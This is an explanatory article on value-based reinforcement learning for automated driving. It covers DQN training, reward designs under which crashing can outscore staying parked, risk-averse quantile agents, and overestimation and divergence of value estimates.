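# Value-based reinforcement learning for automated driving: unstable policies, collisions and safety assurance

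## How a value-based agent drives a car

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and over many repetitions changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. In automated driving, researchers mostly apply it to decisions about what the car does next, such as whether to wait at a junction or pull out, and whether to stay in the lane or overtake. Ordinary control software usually still handles steering and braking.

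A value-based agent learns to estimate the reward that will follow each manoeuvre open to it, and carries out the one with the highest estimate. Whether the car crashes therefore depends largely on whether these estimates rank the manoeuvres correctly in moments when a wrong choice would be disastrous. Such moments are rare both in training and on the road.

### One junction, three manoeuvres

Suppose a car approaches a junction without traffic lights while another car comes from the left. Twice a second, the program driving the first car, called the agent, picks one of three actions: stop, hold its speed, or go, which means accelerate through the junction. It bases each choice on the current state, which here consists of four numbers: each car's speed and distance to the junction. Half a second later, the agent receives a reward and the next state. The reward is +10 for clearing the junction,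 −100 for a collision and −0.1 for any other decision, to penalise delay. These figures are invented for the example. An episode runs from the approach until the car clears the junction or hits something.

The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a car that clears the junction on its fourth decision earns a return of about 9.4, and a car that lets the other one pass and clears on its tenth earns about 8.3. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) illustrates the effect of γ with a toy corridor that has a reward only at one end. At γ = 0, nothing beyond the next step counts, so an agent further back has no reason to move towards the reward. At γ = 1, every route that reaches the reward is worth the same, so the agent has no reason to take the shortest. A value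 in between favours the short route. The discount applies per decision, not per second. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 decisions, which take 17 seconds at four decisions a second and more than a minute at one a second.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The same action in the same state can end well or badly, depending for example on whether the other driver brakes, so standard methods evaluate an action by its average return.

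The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting by the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over what the other road users may do. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The equation therefore expresses long-term value in terms of a single step. An agent that knew the true Q-values would not need to plan, because the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest Q-value, would already be the best one.

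The agent starts with guesses for these values and corrects them by a procedure called Q-learning. Suppose its current estimates at some point on the approach are 4 for stop, 6 for hold and 5 for go. It holds its speed, receives a reward of −0.1, and reaches a state where its estimates are 5, 7 and 8. The equation gives holding a value of −0.1 + 0.99 × 8 = 7.82. The old estimate was 6, so the error is 1.82. The agent moves its estimate for holding a fraction of the way, say a tenth, to 6.18.

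Suppose on another approach the agent is in that first state again, goes, and hits the other car. The collision ends the episode, so there is no future value to add and the target is −100. The estimate for going drops from 5 to 5 + 0.1 × (−100 − 5) = −5.5.

The only observed outcome in the first of these updates was the −0.1. Nearly all of its target came from another of the agent's own estimates, the 8. This is called bootstrapping, and it means that an outcome is slow to affect the values of earlier steps. In Murphy's corridor, the first successful episode changes only the value of the last square before the reward, to 1. The second episode raises the square before that to 0.9, and the third raises the one before that to 0.81. On a road, the decision that made a collision unavoidable can come several steps before the impact, and it can take repeated updates for the penalty to affect that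 decision's value.

### From a table to a network

If there are only a few states, the agent can store its estimates in a table. Q-learning then provably finds the right values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its corrections over time. Traffic has too many possible states for a table. *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) describes a single junction with five vehicles using twenty continuous numbers. Dividing the range of each number into just ten intervals would give a table with 10²⁰ rows.

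The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. It became famous around 2015 for beating people at Atari video games, and it is still the standard value-based method. Xie and Liu's version is small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, nine outputs and roughly 73,000 adjustable weights in total. Training repeats the following loop.

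1. The agent observes the state. With a small probability ε it takes a random action, and otherwise the one with the highest Q-value.
2. It stores what happened (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience.
3. It draws a random batch from the buffer, 64 experiences in Xie and Liu's case.
4. For each experience it computes the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), exactly as above. The Q-values in the target come from a second network, the target network, which is an older copy of the first.
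5. The loss is the average squared difference between the targets and the first network's current estimates. The agent adjusts the weights a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller.
6. From time to time it copies the current weights into the target network.

Xie and Liu ran 2.5 million such updates in each of five training runs, which differed only in their random choices.

The agent takes some actions at random because if it always took the action it rated highest, it would never discover that another was better. Random actions also cause crashes, which is one good reason to train in a simulator. The buffer lets the agent use each experience many times and breaks up the sequence of near-identical moments that driving produces. The target network slows changes to the targets. Without it, every correction would also shift the targets, so that the network, as Murphy puts it, is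 "chasing its own tail", and the estimates can grow without limit. Murphy calls this remedy a heuristic.

After training, the agent stops taking random actions and follows the greedy policy, which always chooses the action with the highest estimated value. All states share the same weights, so correcting the values for one traffic situation also changes them in others. The greedy choice depends only on the order of the values, so it is the same whether the estimates for two actions are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. In the second case, a small shift in the estimates is enough to reverse the choice.

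Most driving studies use a variant of DQN. *Double* DQN uses one network to pick the best next action and the other to evaluate it, which makes the maximum less likely to be overestimated (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). *Duelling* DQN separately estimates the value of the state and how much each action adds to or subtracts from it. *Distributional* methods learn the whole spread of possible returns instead of the average. Hoel, Wolff and Laine applied them to junctions with a blocked view in *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021). The spread matters because, in the junction example, an average return of 4.5 may mean a guaranteed 4.5, or a 95% chance of +10 and a 5% chance of −100.

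### The usual driving set-up

The published agents are very similar. Their input is a list of the positions and speeds of the car and a few nearby vehicles, normally taken straight from the simulator. The simulations don't include cameras, sensor errors or misidentified objects unless researchers add them. Xie and Liu's junction task is about as simple as such a task can be. The other four vehicles keep a constant speed whatever the agent does, all vehicles drive straight on and are treated as points, and an episode lasts at most 20 seconds.

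The agent chooses its action from a short list. In *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections* (2017), it could wait or go, and once it chose to go, the car continued until it had crossed or collided. The agent in *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) could stop, creep at 1 metre per second or drive at 5. Xie and Liu's agent chooses from nine accelerations between −4 and +4 metres per second squared. On motorways the list usually has five actions: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down, and idle, which keeps the current lane and speed. *New Spiking Architecture for Multi-Modal Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this list in Highway-env, a popular lightweight simulator, with four lanes and about fifty vehicles.

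Xie and Liu's agent makes a decision every 0.25 seconds, the agent at the occluded junction every 0.5 seconds, and the Highway-env agent every second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in the shortest of these intervals and 14 metres in the longest before the agent can change its decision.

Conventional software turns the agent's choice into motion. In *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning* (2018), the agent sets a short-term goal, such as yielding to a particular crossing car, and a controller works out the acceleration. *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (2019) uses model predictive control for this step, a method that repeatedly computes the best trajectory for the next stretch of time and can take safety limits into account. This division makes learning easier because the agent has few options and makes decisions infrequently.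 Earlier work at junctions had also found that learning when to set off generally worked better than learning a full acceleration profile.

Hand-written code also does some of the safe driving. In the Highway-env set-up, the software silently replaces a lane change off the edge of the road with "idle". The DQN in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) can select a lane change but not its direction. A separate rule picks the target lane using safety indicators for the nearby vehicles, and the motion control of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, carries out the manoeuvre. A low collision rate in such a system is therefore only partly due to the learned values.

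### Methods that learn the policy directly

The short list of actions matters because a value-based agent has to find the action with the highest value, both to act and to compute its training targets. With nine accelerations it only has to compare nine numbers, but when steering angle and throttle position can vary continuously, finding the maximum becomes an optimisation problem of its own. One compromise is the parametrised DQN in *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026), which combines a three-way lane decision with two continuous accelerations. Most researchers who want continuous control use a different family of methods.

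Policy-gradient methods do not need the maximum. The network outputs the policy itself, usually as a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that led to high returns. Murphy notes that for many kinds of policy, these methods provably converge to a solution that is at least locally optimal, while Q-learning with a network may diverge. However, the training signal is noisy because a single episode gives little information about which of its many actions produced the return, so learning can be slow.

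Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training two networks, an actor that represents the policy and a critic that estimates values. The actor learns from how much better or worse the results are than the critic estimated. The best-known example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how much each update can change the policy.

An actor-critic also learns values, commonly by bootstrapping, and its critic can be wrong in many of the same ways as a DQN. A DQN uses its values to choose every action, so a wrong ranking immediately produces a wrong manoeuvre. A wrong critic instead distorts the actor's training, after which the actor can drive without the critic. Xie and Liu's actor-critic also differs from DQN in its critic's target, which uses the action the actor would take next rather than the maximum over all actions. That maximum causes a bias peculiar to Q-learning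 and related methods.

### Where value-based agents stand today

Researchers still use value-based agents for discrete driving decisions. Besides the motorway and car-following studies above, *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses a duelling double DQN to choose between changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right and staying in lane. These studies were all done in simulators. Hoel and colleagues observed in 2021 that most such work both trains and tests in simulation.

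The largest driving planners with a published training method use methods other than value-based reinforcement learning. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, trained one policy with PPO by letting simulated road users, all controlled by copies of the policy, drive 1.6 billion kilometres among each other. The policy beat the previous best results on three benchmarks and averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents in the team's own simulator, with settings that favoured safety. The team states that these results all come from simulation and do not yet support any claim about real roads. The training also used a critic, which gave low values to cars taking a corner too fast or closing quickly on another vehicle. The team used the critic's predictions to discard up to 80% of the training samples, those in which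 nothing surprising happened.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) also used PPO in *CaRL*, training on 300 million samples in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. They write that planners have traditionally been rule-based and that the popular learned alternative is to imitate human drivers. Their agent scored 64 on their CARLA benchmark, far ahead of the other reinforcement-learning planners they tested. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it used advance information about each test scenario that no real car would have.

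Waymo and PlusAI, which have vehicles on the road, do not name their learning algorithms. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the robotaxi company trains its driver by reinforcement learning in simulation, that a generative model then produces trajectories for the car, and that a separate onboard layer checks them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer a "hard backstop". In PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the planner of a self-driving truck generates several candidate trajectories, a safety layer screens them, and the truck follows the best of those that pass. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* names GRPO as a learning algorithm for the training software the company offers to carmakers and researchers. GRPO is a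 policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task with one another and has no critic.

None of these accounts describes a DQN controlling a car on public roads. Systems whose makers say little could still contain a value-based component. Choosing the highest-scoring of several candidate trajectories closely resembles the greedy rule, although the score need not be a learned return. For now, value-based driving agents seem to be a research method, tested on small problems in simulators.

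## Writing the reward so that the best policy does not crash

An agent can learn its Q-values perfectly and still drive into other cars. The greedy policy maximises the average return, so if the reward function scores many quick arrivals and an occasional crash above patient driving, the best policy crashes occasionally. Further training does not fix this, because the policy is already optimal for that reward.

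### When a crash outscores a parked car

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) looks for this fault in published rewards. It reviews 19 papers and reconstructs the rewards of ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping rules, so the reconstruction relied largely on writing to the researchers. The paper then applies eight sanity checks. Four expose definite flaws: bonuses for driving style instead of results, a ranking of trips that people would reject, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes such as driving in circles to collect a progress reward. The other four reveal warning signs: missing goals, goals that count twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description.

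The simplest check compares the return for driving well until a crash halfway to the destination with the return for never leaving the parking space. Nine of the ten rewards allow this comparison, and seven of the nine give the crash the higher return. In the paper that introduced CARLA, for instance, the reward added one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 points for a total wreck. For a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues calculated returns of 0 for staying parked, 501 for crashing halfway and 1,003 for arriving. In another paper, a motorway agent lost 10 points in a collision but could earn up to 1 point for speed at every time step. Under Knox and colleagues' assumptions, the half kilometre before the crash took about 675 time steps.

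All nine rewards rank a safe arrival above a crash, so an agent that could always arrive safely would do so. The wrong ranking matters when the agent must choose between risking a crash and waiting a long time. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision, ramming the obstacle is the better policy.

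The discount limits how far per-decision penalties can add up. Knox and colleagues left it out of their totals, although nearly all of the papers trained with one. In the junction example above, the penalty is 0.1 per decision and γ is 0.99, so even an endless wait adds up to a penalty of only 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. A collision penalty of 100 is therefore large enough to rule out this particular failure, but a penalty of 5 is not.

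### The crash rate at which driving pays

A stricter check finds the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are worth the same. Let S be the return of a safe trip, C the return of a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and I the return of staying parked. If a trip ends safely with probability p, the two options are equal when

I = p · S + (1 − p) · C

which rearranges to

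p / (1 − p) = (I − C) / (S − I)

The left side is the number of safe trips per crash. The crashed trip adds another half, so for trips of length L:

distance per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) · L

Suppose arriving earns +10, crashing −10 and parking 0, and every trip is 10 km long. Driving and parking then earn the same if the car completes one safe trip per crash, which is one crash every 15 km if the crashed trip counts as 5 km. A car that crashes once every 16 km therefore earns more by driving than by staying parked. Moving the threshold to one crash per 500,000 km, or 49,999.5 safe trips per crash, requires a crash penalty of 499,995.

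That ratio looks absurd only because the units are arbitrary. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, and note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a trip is worth $20, one death cancels the value of 580,000 trips.

Only two of the nine published rewards have an indifference point, at 1.02 km and 0.11 km per crash. Under the other seven, driving scores better than not driving even when a crash is certain. Even the strictest of the nine permits a crash rate 2,000 times that of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash risk Knox and colleagues put at 37 times that of a sober one.

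Two of these cases should be judged less harshly. One reward comes from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from road standards. The figure of 0.11 km comes from a junction task with a route of only 20 metres, so converting it to kilometres exaggerates the problem. The threshold is about five safe crossings per crash, which would still allow a crash roughly every 5 km on a road with one junction per kilometre.

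Low collision penalties are still in use. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If staying parked earns zero and the smaller speed and progress terms are ignored, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever more than two trips in seven end safely and the rest end in collisions with vehicles. This reward is a weak restraint by itself, though it isn't the only one on the agent, since the work is about controlling rare risks.

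In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) deliberately use low collision penalties. They draw each simulated driver's collision weight at random so that the traffic contains both careful and reckless drivers. At 15 metres per second, the maximum penalty for hitting another vehicle is 2.5 points, equal to the reward for ten route markers.

### Bonuses for driving style

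A reward that comes only at the end of a trip gives the agent little to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. Some rewards penalised changing lanes or straying from the lane centre, and others gave a bonus for overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles.

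The agent maximises the bonus even when doing so does not serve the bonus's purpose. A penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car should move away from an erratic driver. One of the 13 papers, on the racing game, reports that its car took poor lines through the track partly because the reward kept it in the middle.

Designers can shape a reward safely by giving every state a score Φ, say for closeness to the destination, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. If Φ is zero wherever an episode ends, these additions cancel over a whole trip, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. They can therefore speed up learning but cannot change which policy is best, and driving in circles earns nothing extra. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues examined closely had this guarantee, and none was even described in a way that separated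 the shaping from the goal. All eight research teams that explained their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily.

Despite this criticism, *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still rewards speed and penalises distance from the lane centre. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a more careful reward. It multiplies progress by factors for driving quality that never fall below 0.1, so clumsy progress receives a smaller reward, but still some. A collision replaces the return for the whole 3.2-second stretch with −5 and removes any value from what would have followed.

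Shaping is easier to defend when it concerns danger. A flat collision penalty is the same for a scrape in a car park as for a high-speed impact, and it does not distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a penalty that reflects the severity of the crash and a continuous penalty for risk, for example when the time to collision (the time until impact if nobody changes speed) is short. The emergency-braking agent in *How to Brake?* (2025) has both, so it learns from crashes and also from close calls, which are far more common.

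### What a huge penalty does to training

Setting a very large collision penalty, such as 500,000, increases the variance of the return. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) quantified this effect in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. If a trip ends in a crash with probability p and ordinary returns are around 1, the penalty has to be much larger than 1/p to discourage the crash. The variance then grows roughly as p times the square of the penalty.

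At one crash per 500,000 km and 10 km per trip, the crash probability p is about 1 in 50,000 per trip. A penalty of 500,000 lowers the average return by 10, which cancels the reward for arriving, but it also gives individual returns a standard deviation of about 2,200. The agent needs 50,000 trips on average to have one crash, and estimating the average return with a standard error of 1 point takes about 5 million trips, or 50 million km.

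In a DQN, that crash produces a target some 50,000 times larger than usual. The loss squares the error, so one such experience outweighs the other 63 in its batch, and because the network's weights are shared, the correction also changes values unrelated to the crash. Hoel and colleagues cite such numerical problems as a reason not to simply raise the penalty.

The usual remedies protect training by weakening the crash penalty. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) clips every reward to between −20 and 50, so the penalty for a crash can never exceed 20. The Huber loss, which Hoel and colleagues use, is quadratic for small errors but only linear for large ones. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 nine times out of ten and otherwise causes a crash. With their Huber threshold of 10, the estimate that minimises the loss is about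 8.9 whether the crash penalty is 20 or 500,000, although the true averages are 7 and about −50,000 respectively.

Another objection to heavy collision penalties is that they teach the car not to move. Early in training the agent crashes so often that parking is the best policy it can find, and it can't learn to drive while parked. Knox and colleagues reply that such an agent has correctly learned that it isn't fit to drive. The reward should describe the task, regardless of the agent's current skill. Designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

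The reply seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test either remedy. Increasing the penalty gradually also still ends at the full penalty, which brings back all of its variance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that no numerical trick would solve the problem and moved safety into hard constraints outside the learned policy.

### A fast policy that crashes in one episode out of ten

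In Hoel and colleagues' experiments, a well-trained agent accepts a risk. The agent drives a 12-metre lorry that starts 200 metres from a junction where obstacles hide the crossing traffic. It has to give way, and once a second it chooses to stop, cruise or go. The reward is +10 for crossing safely and −10 for a collision. Coming within 2.5 metres of another vehicle lengthwise, or 1 metre sideways, also gives −10 but does not end the episode. The simulated cars ignore the lorry, which causes more collisions and makes differences between policies easier to see.

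In sparse traffic, with a car arriving every ten seconds on average, the DQN collided in 10.7% of test episodes, and a distributional agent that also maximised the average return collided in 10.8%. Both had learned to drive through at full speed whenever they saw no crossing car. In one such approach that ended in a crash, the distributional agent had estimated a small probability, below 10%, of a negative return, but it drove through because that still had the highest estimated average return.

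When Hoel and colleagues trained the same type of agent on the worse half of its outcomes, it slowed down before the hidden area and collided in 0.1% of episodes. The mean crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

Discounting gives the fast policy a higher average return than the slow one, despite its crashes. Without discounting, and leaving out near misses, the fast policy earns about 0.892 × 10 − 0.108 × 10 = 7.8 and the slow one 10.0. But γ is 0.95 per one-second step, so a reward keeps 44% of its value after 15.8 seconds and only 29% after 24 seconds. This reduces the fast policy's return to about 3.5 and the slow one's to about 2.9. At this discount, the fast policy would score higher unless it crashed in more than about 17% of episodes.

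The fast policy would lose its lead if it incurred a near-miss penalty in an extra 13% of episodes. But Hoel and colleagues state that it maximises the expected return in this traffic. A designer could not tell from the +10 and −10 rewards alone that the discount makes saving eight seconds worth a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

### Training on the worst outcomes

The risk-averse agent in this experiment relies on quantiles of the return. The return falls below its 10% quantile one time in ten. To learn this quantile, the network lowers its estimate with a weight of 0.9 when an outcome is below the estimate, and raises it with a weight of 0.1 when an outcome is above. These corrections balance when a tenth of the outcomes lie below the estimate. Hoel and colleagues use an implicit quantile network (IQN), which takes the desired quantile as an extra input, so one network can estimate the whole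 distribution. The spread it learns reflects aleatoric uncertainty, the part that more training would not remove, such as whether a hidden car is about to appear.

An ordinary agent averages over all quantiles, but a risk-averse agent can average over only the lowest ones, which gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR at level 0.5 is the average return over the worse half of outcomes, and at level 1 it is the ordinary average. In the sparse-traffic example, the worse half of the fast policy's outcomes contains all of its crashes, so its value falls from 3.5 to about 2.5. The slow policy's value stays at about 2.9, so it now ranks first.

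*Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) notes that when crashes are rare, the distribution of returns has two peaks, one for success and one for crashes. It uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) to give the low-return peak more weight.

In dense traffic, with a car every two seconds, lower levels again bought safety with time:

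| Agent | Collisions (% of episodes) | Mean crossing time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0 | 31.7 |
| IQN, CVaR level 1 | 1.7 | 33.0 |
| IQN, CVaR level 0.75 | 1.0 | 34.2 |
| IQN, CVaR level 0.5 | 0.6 | 37.0 |
| IQN, CVaR level 0.25 | 0.4 | 40.6 |
| IQN, CVaR level 0.1 | 0.2 | 45.0 |

The first two agents are both trained to maximize average return, so the reward does not explain why the DQN collided more than twice as often as the other.

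Hoel and colleagues use a small example to show that training at level 1 and then lowering the CVaR level can produce a worse policy than training at the lower level. In the first state, the agent can quit with a return of 0 or continue to a second state, where it can take a gamble or a certain return of 1. An agent trained on averages would gamble there, so its estimate for continuing includes the gamble's losses. If the designer then lowers the CVaR level, the agent quits to avoid those losses and gets 0, whereas an agent trained at the lower level would continue and take the certain 1. The estimated distribution is valid only if the agent later acts as it was trained to, and lowering the level changes how it acts. An earlier driving study found fewer collisions after lowering the level of a trained agent, so this approach can work, but it isn't guaranteed to.

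Hoel and colleagues' alternative needs no retraining. They kept the agent trained on average returns but made it stop before the junction, if it still could, whenever the standard deviation of its chosen action's estimated returns exceeded a limit. With a limit of 2, collisions fell to 0.2% and the mean crossing time was 39.2 seconds, nearly six seconds less than with CVaR at the same collision rate. With a limit of 1, the collision rate rounded to zero, but crossing took 61.2 seconds on average. The method only works where a safe fallback exists.

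### Separate estimates of risk and reward

Both approaches still read the risk from a return in which crashes and delays have already been added together. Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022), in *How to Learn from Risk*, keep them apart. Their SafeDQN learns the usual Q-value and, with a second network, a risk value Q_C, the expected discounted number of future crashes. It picks the action with the highest

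Q(s, a) − λ · Q_C(s, a)

(The paper prints a plus sign, which only works if costs are negative.) A fixed λ would be just another collision penalty, making the policy too timid if set high and too reckless if set low. SafeDQN therefore adjusts λ every 2,000 steps, raising it if recent episodes had more than one crash per thousand and lowering it if they had fewer. Knox and colleagues similarly proposed a collision weight that changes during training. With the published settings, however, λ could fall by at most 1 from its starting value of 100 during training, so that value was still chosen by hand.

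In six simulated traffic scenarios, the selected SafeDQN policies had no crashes in five and crashed in 18% of episodes in the sixth, ordinary motorway driving. Plain DQN had no crashes in three scenarios but crashed in 30% of right turns. Schmidt and colleagues chose these policies from the tenth of each training run with the fewest crashes and tested each for only 100 episodes, so the zero crash rates are imprecise. SafeDQN also traded some progress for safety, earning far less reward than PPO at the roundabout and the motorway merge.

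Because reward and risk are estimated separately, each estimate can be checked on its own. In the five scenarios without crashes, Q_C had flagged 81 to 96% of the actions that immediately led to a crash during training, and most of its alarms were correct. In motorway driving, about four out of five alarms were false. Q's estimates are based on the car going on to maximise reward, while Q_C's are based on it going on to minimise risk. A dangerous action can therefore get a low risk estimate from Q_C because the estimate relies on cautious driving that never follows. A variant that used the same next action for both networks oscillated less, but crashed in 38% of the motorway episodes. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Leng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same separation to an actor-critic, with extra critics that estimate only risk.

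Ranking the goals avoids setting fixed weights between them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained an IQN agent with separate value estimates for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, ranked in that order. A lower goal can decide only between actions that are about equally good on the higher ones. At unfamiliar junctions in CARLA, with the heaviest traffic, the agent collided in 35% of episodes, compared with 54% for an IQN trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards. The ranked agent collided in 74% of episodes when it compared actions by CVaR instead of by their whole distributions, so CVaR does not make every agent safer.

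If safety always ranks above progress, a negligible gain in clearance outweighs any amount of progress, and the agent may never set off. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore treat actions as equal when their safety scores differ by less than a set tolerance. Halving that tolerance from 0.4 to 0.2 cut the collision rate in the heaviest traffic from 51% to 35%, so the designer still has to trade safety against progress when choosing the tolerance.

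## Training the value network and where its errors come from

In dense traffic, the DQN collided more than twice as often as the distributional agent, most likely because the DQN's Q-values were less accurate. The reward could not explain the difference. Every trained network has some errors in its Q-values, and they matter when they change which action ranks highest.

### The highest of nine noisy estimates

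Suppose all nine accelerations from Xie and Liu's junction are truly worth 5 in some state, and the network's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the nine is on average about 1.49 too high, because taking the maximum selects the largest error. With the five usual motorway actions the excess is 1.16, and with two actions it is 0.56.

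This overestimation does not require random or independent errors. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that if m actions are equally good and their errors cancel out exactly, the highest estimate is still too high by at least

√(C / (m − 1))

where C is the mean squared error. For nine actions and C = 1, that is 0.35. The source of the errors does not matter. They may come from unpredictable traffic, from too little data, or from a network that cannot fit the true values. More data helps only slowly. For a simple problem with one noisy choice, *ADDQ* (2025) derives a minimum bias that shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving it takes four times as many.

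An example from Murphy shows how this can change a decision. The agent can end the episode at once for a reward of 0, or move to a second state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Ending the episode is better on average, but after a few tries some action in the second state will have had a lucky result, so the agent estimates a positive value for that state and goes there.

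Bootstrapping passes the bias on to earlier states. If the maximum in the next state is 1.49 too high and γ is 0.99, the training target is 1.47 too high. The estimate moves towards that target and is then used in the maximum for the state before it. If every state added an error of the same size, the bias would grow to about 14 over ten decisions, which is more than the reward of 10 for clearing the junction in the earlier example. The bias is usually smaller in real training, because repeated updates average out some of the noise and because the maximum is less biased when one action is clearly the best.

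Overestimation can change the policy only if it is uneven, because raising every value by the same amount leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted curves to exact values at a few sample points, and the fit was worst where the points were far apart. In driving, near-collisions are among the states with the fewest samples, so large errors are likely there. During training, the agent partly corrects overestimates by trying the overrated actions, crashing and lowering its estimates, but this correction stops when training ends.

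### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning trains two sets of Q-values on different experiences. One picks the best next action and the other supplies its value. In the earlier example, the agent's estimates in the next state were 5 for stop, 7 for hold and 8 for go, which gave a target of 7.82. Suppose a second network has 6, 7 and 6.5 for the same actions. The first network picks go, the second values it at 6.5, and the target is −0.1 + 0.99 × 6.5 = 6.34. If the first network ranked go highest because it overestimated its value by chance, the second is unlikely to have made the same error.

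The bias disappears when all actions are equally good and the two sets of errors are independent. If some actions are better than others, the method can underestimate values, because the first network sometimes picks an inferior action and the target then contains that action's lower value.

Double DQN avoids training a second network by using the target network to evaluate the chosen action. But the target network is an older copy of the network being trained, so the two share many errors. Immediately after each copy, they are identical and the method is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning.

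Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two games, *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, scores fell just as the value estimates rose sharply, but in *Pong* DQN played optimally even though its values were slightly too high. Double DQN raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 games. Their method trains two Q-functions that share most of their layers and evaluate each other's choices. It overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and played better in 47. Giving each Q-function its own network reduced the bias further, often to the point of underestimation, but improved scores less. Also giving each its own replay buffer reduced the bias again but made the agent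 much worse, so lower bias does not guarantee a better policy.

Other remedies average several old networks or take the lowest of several estimates. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reviews these methods and notes that they mainly correct the target, while researchers have paid less attention to other causes of error in training.

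### How estimates can grow without limit

Value estimates can also explode without any maximum or any noise. This can happen when training combines three things, known as the deadly triad:

- function approximation, such as a network whose weights all states share;
- bootstrapping;
- off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from actions that another policy chose.

DQN combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. It is off-policy because its replay buffer holds random actions and actions chosen by older policies, while its targets assume that the agent will always take the best action from the next state on.

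Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the danger with a classic two-state example. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to itself. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. A single weight w determines both estimates, which are w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. Setting w to 0 would make both estimates correct.

Start at w = 1, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, and update only state 1. Its target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and its estimate is 1, so the error is 0.98 and w rises to 1.098. But this also raises the value of state 2 to 2.196, so the next target is higher still. In general, each update changes the weight by

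Δw = 0.1 · (2γ − 1) · w

which moves w away from 0 whenever γ is greater than ½. After 10 updates w is about 2.5, and after 100 it is about 11,500.

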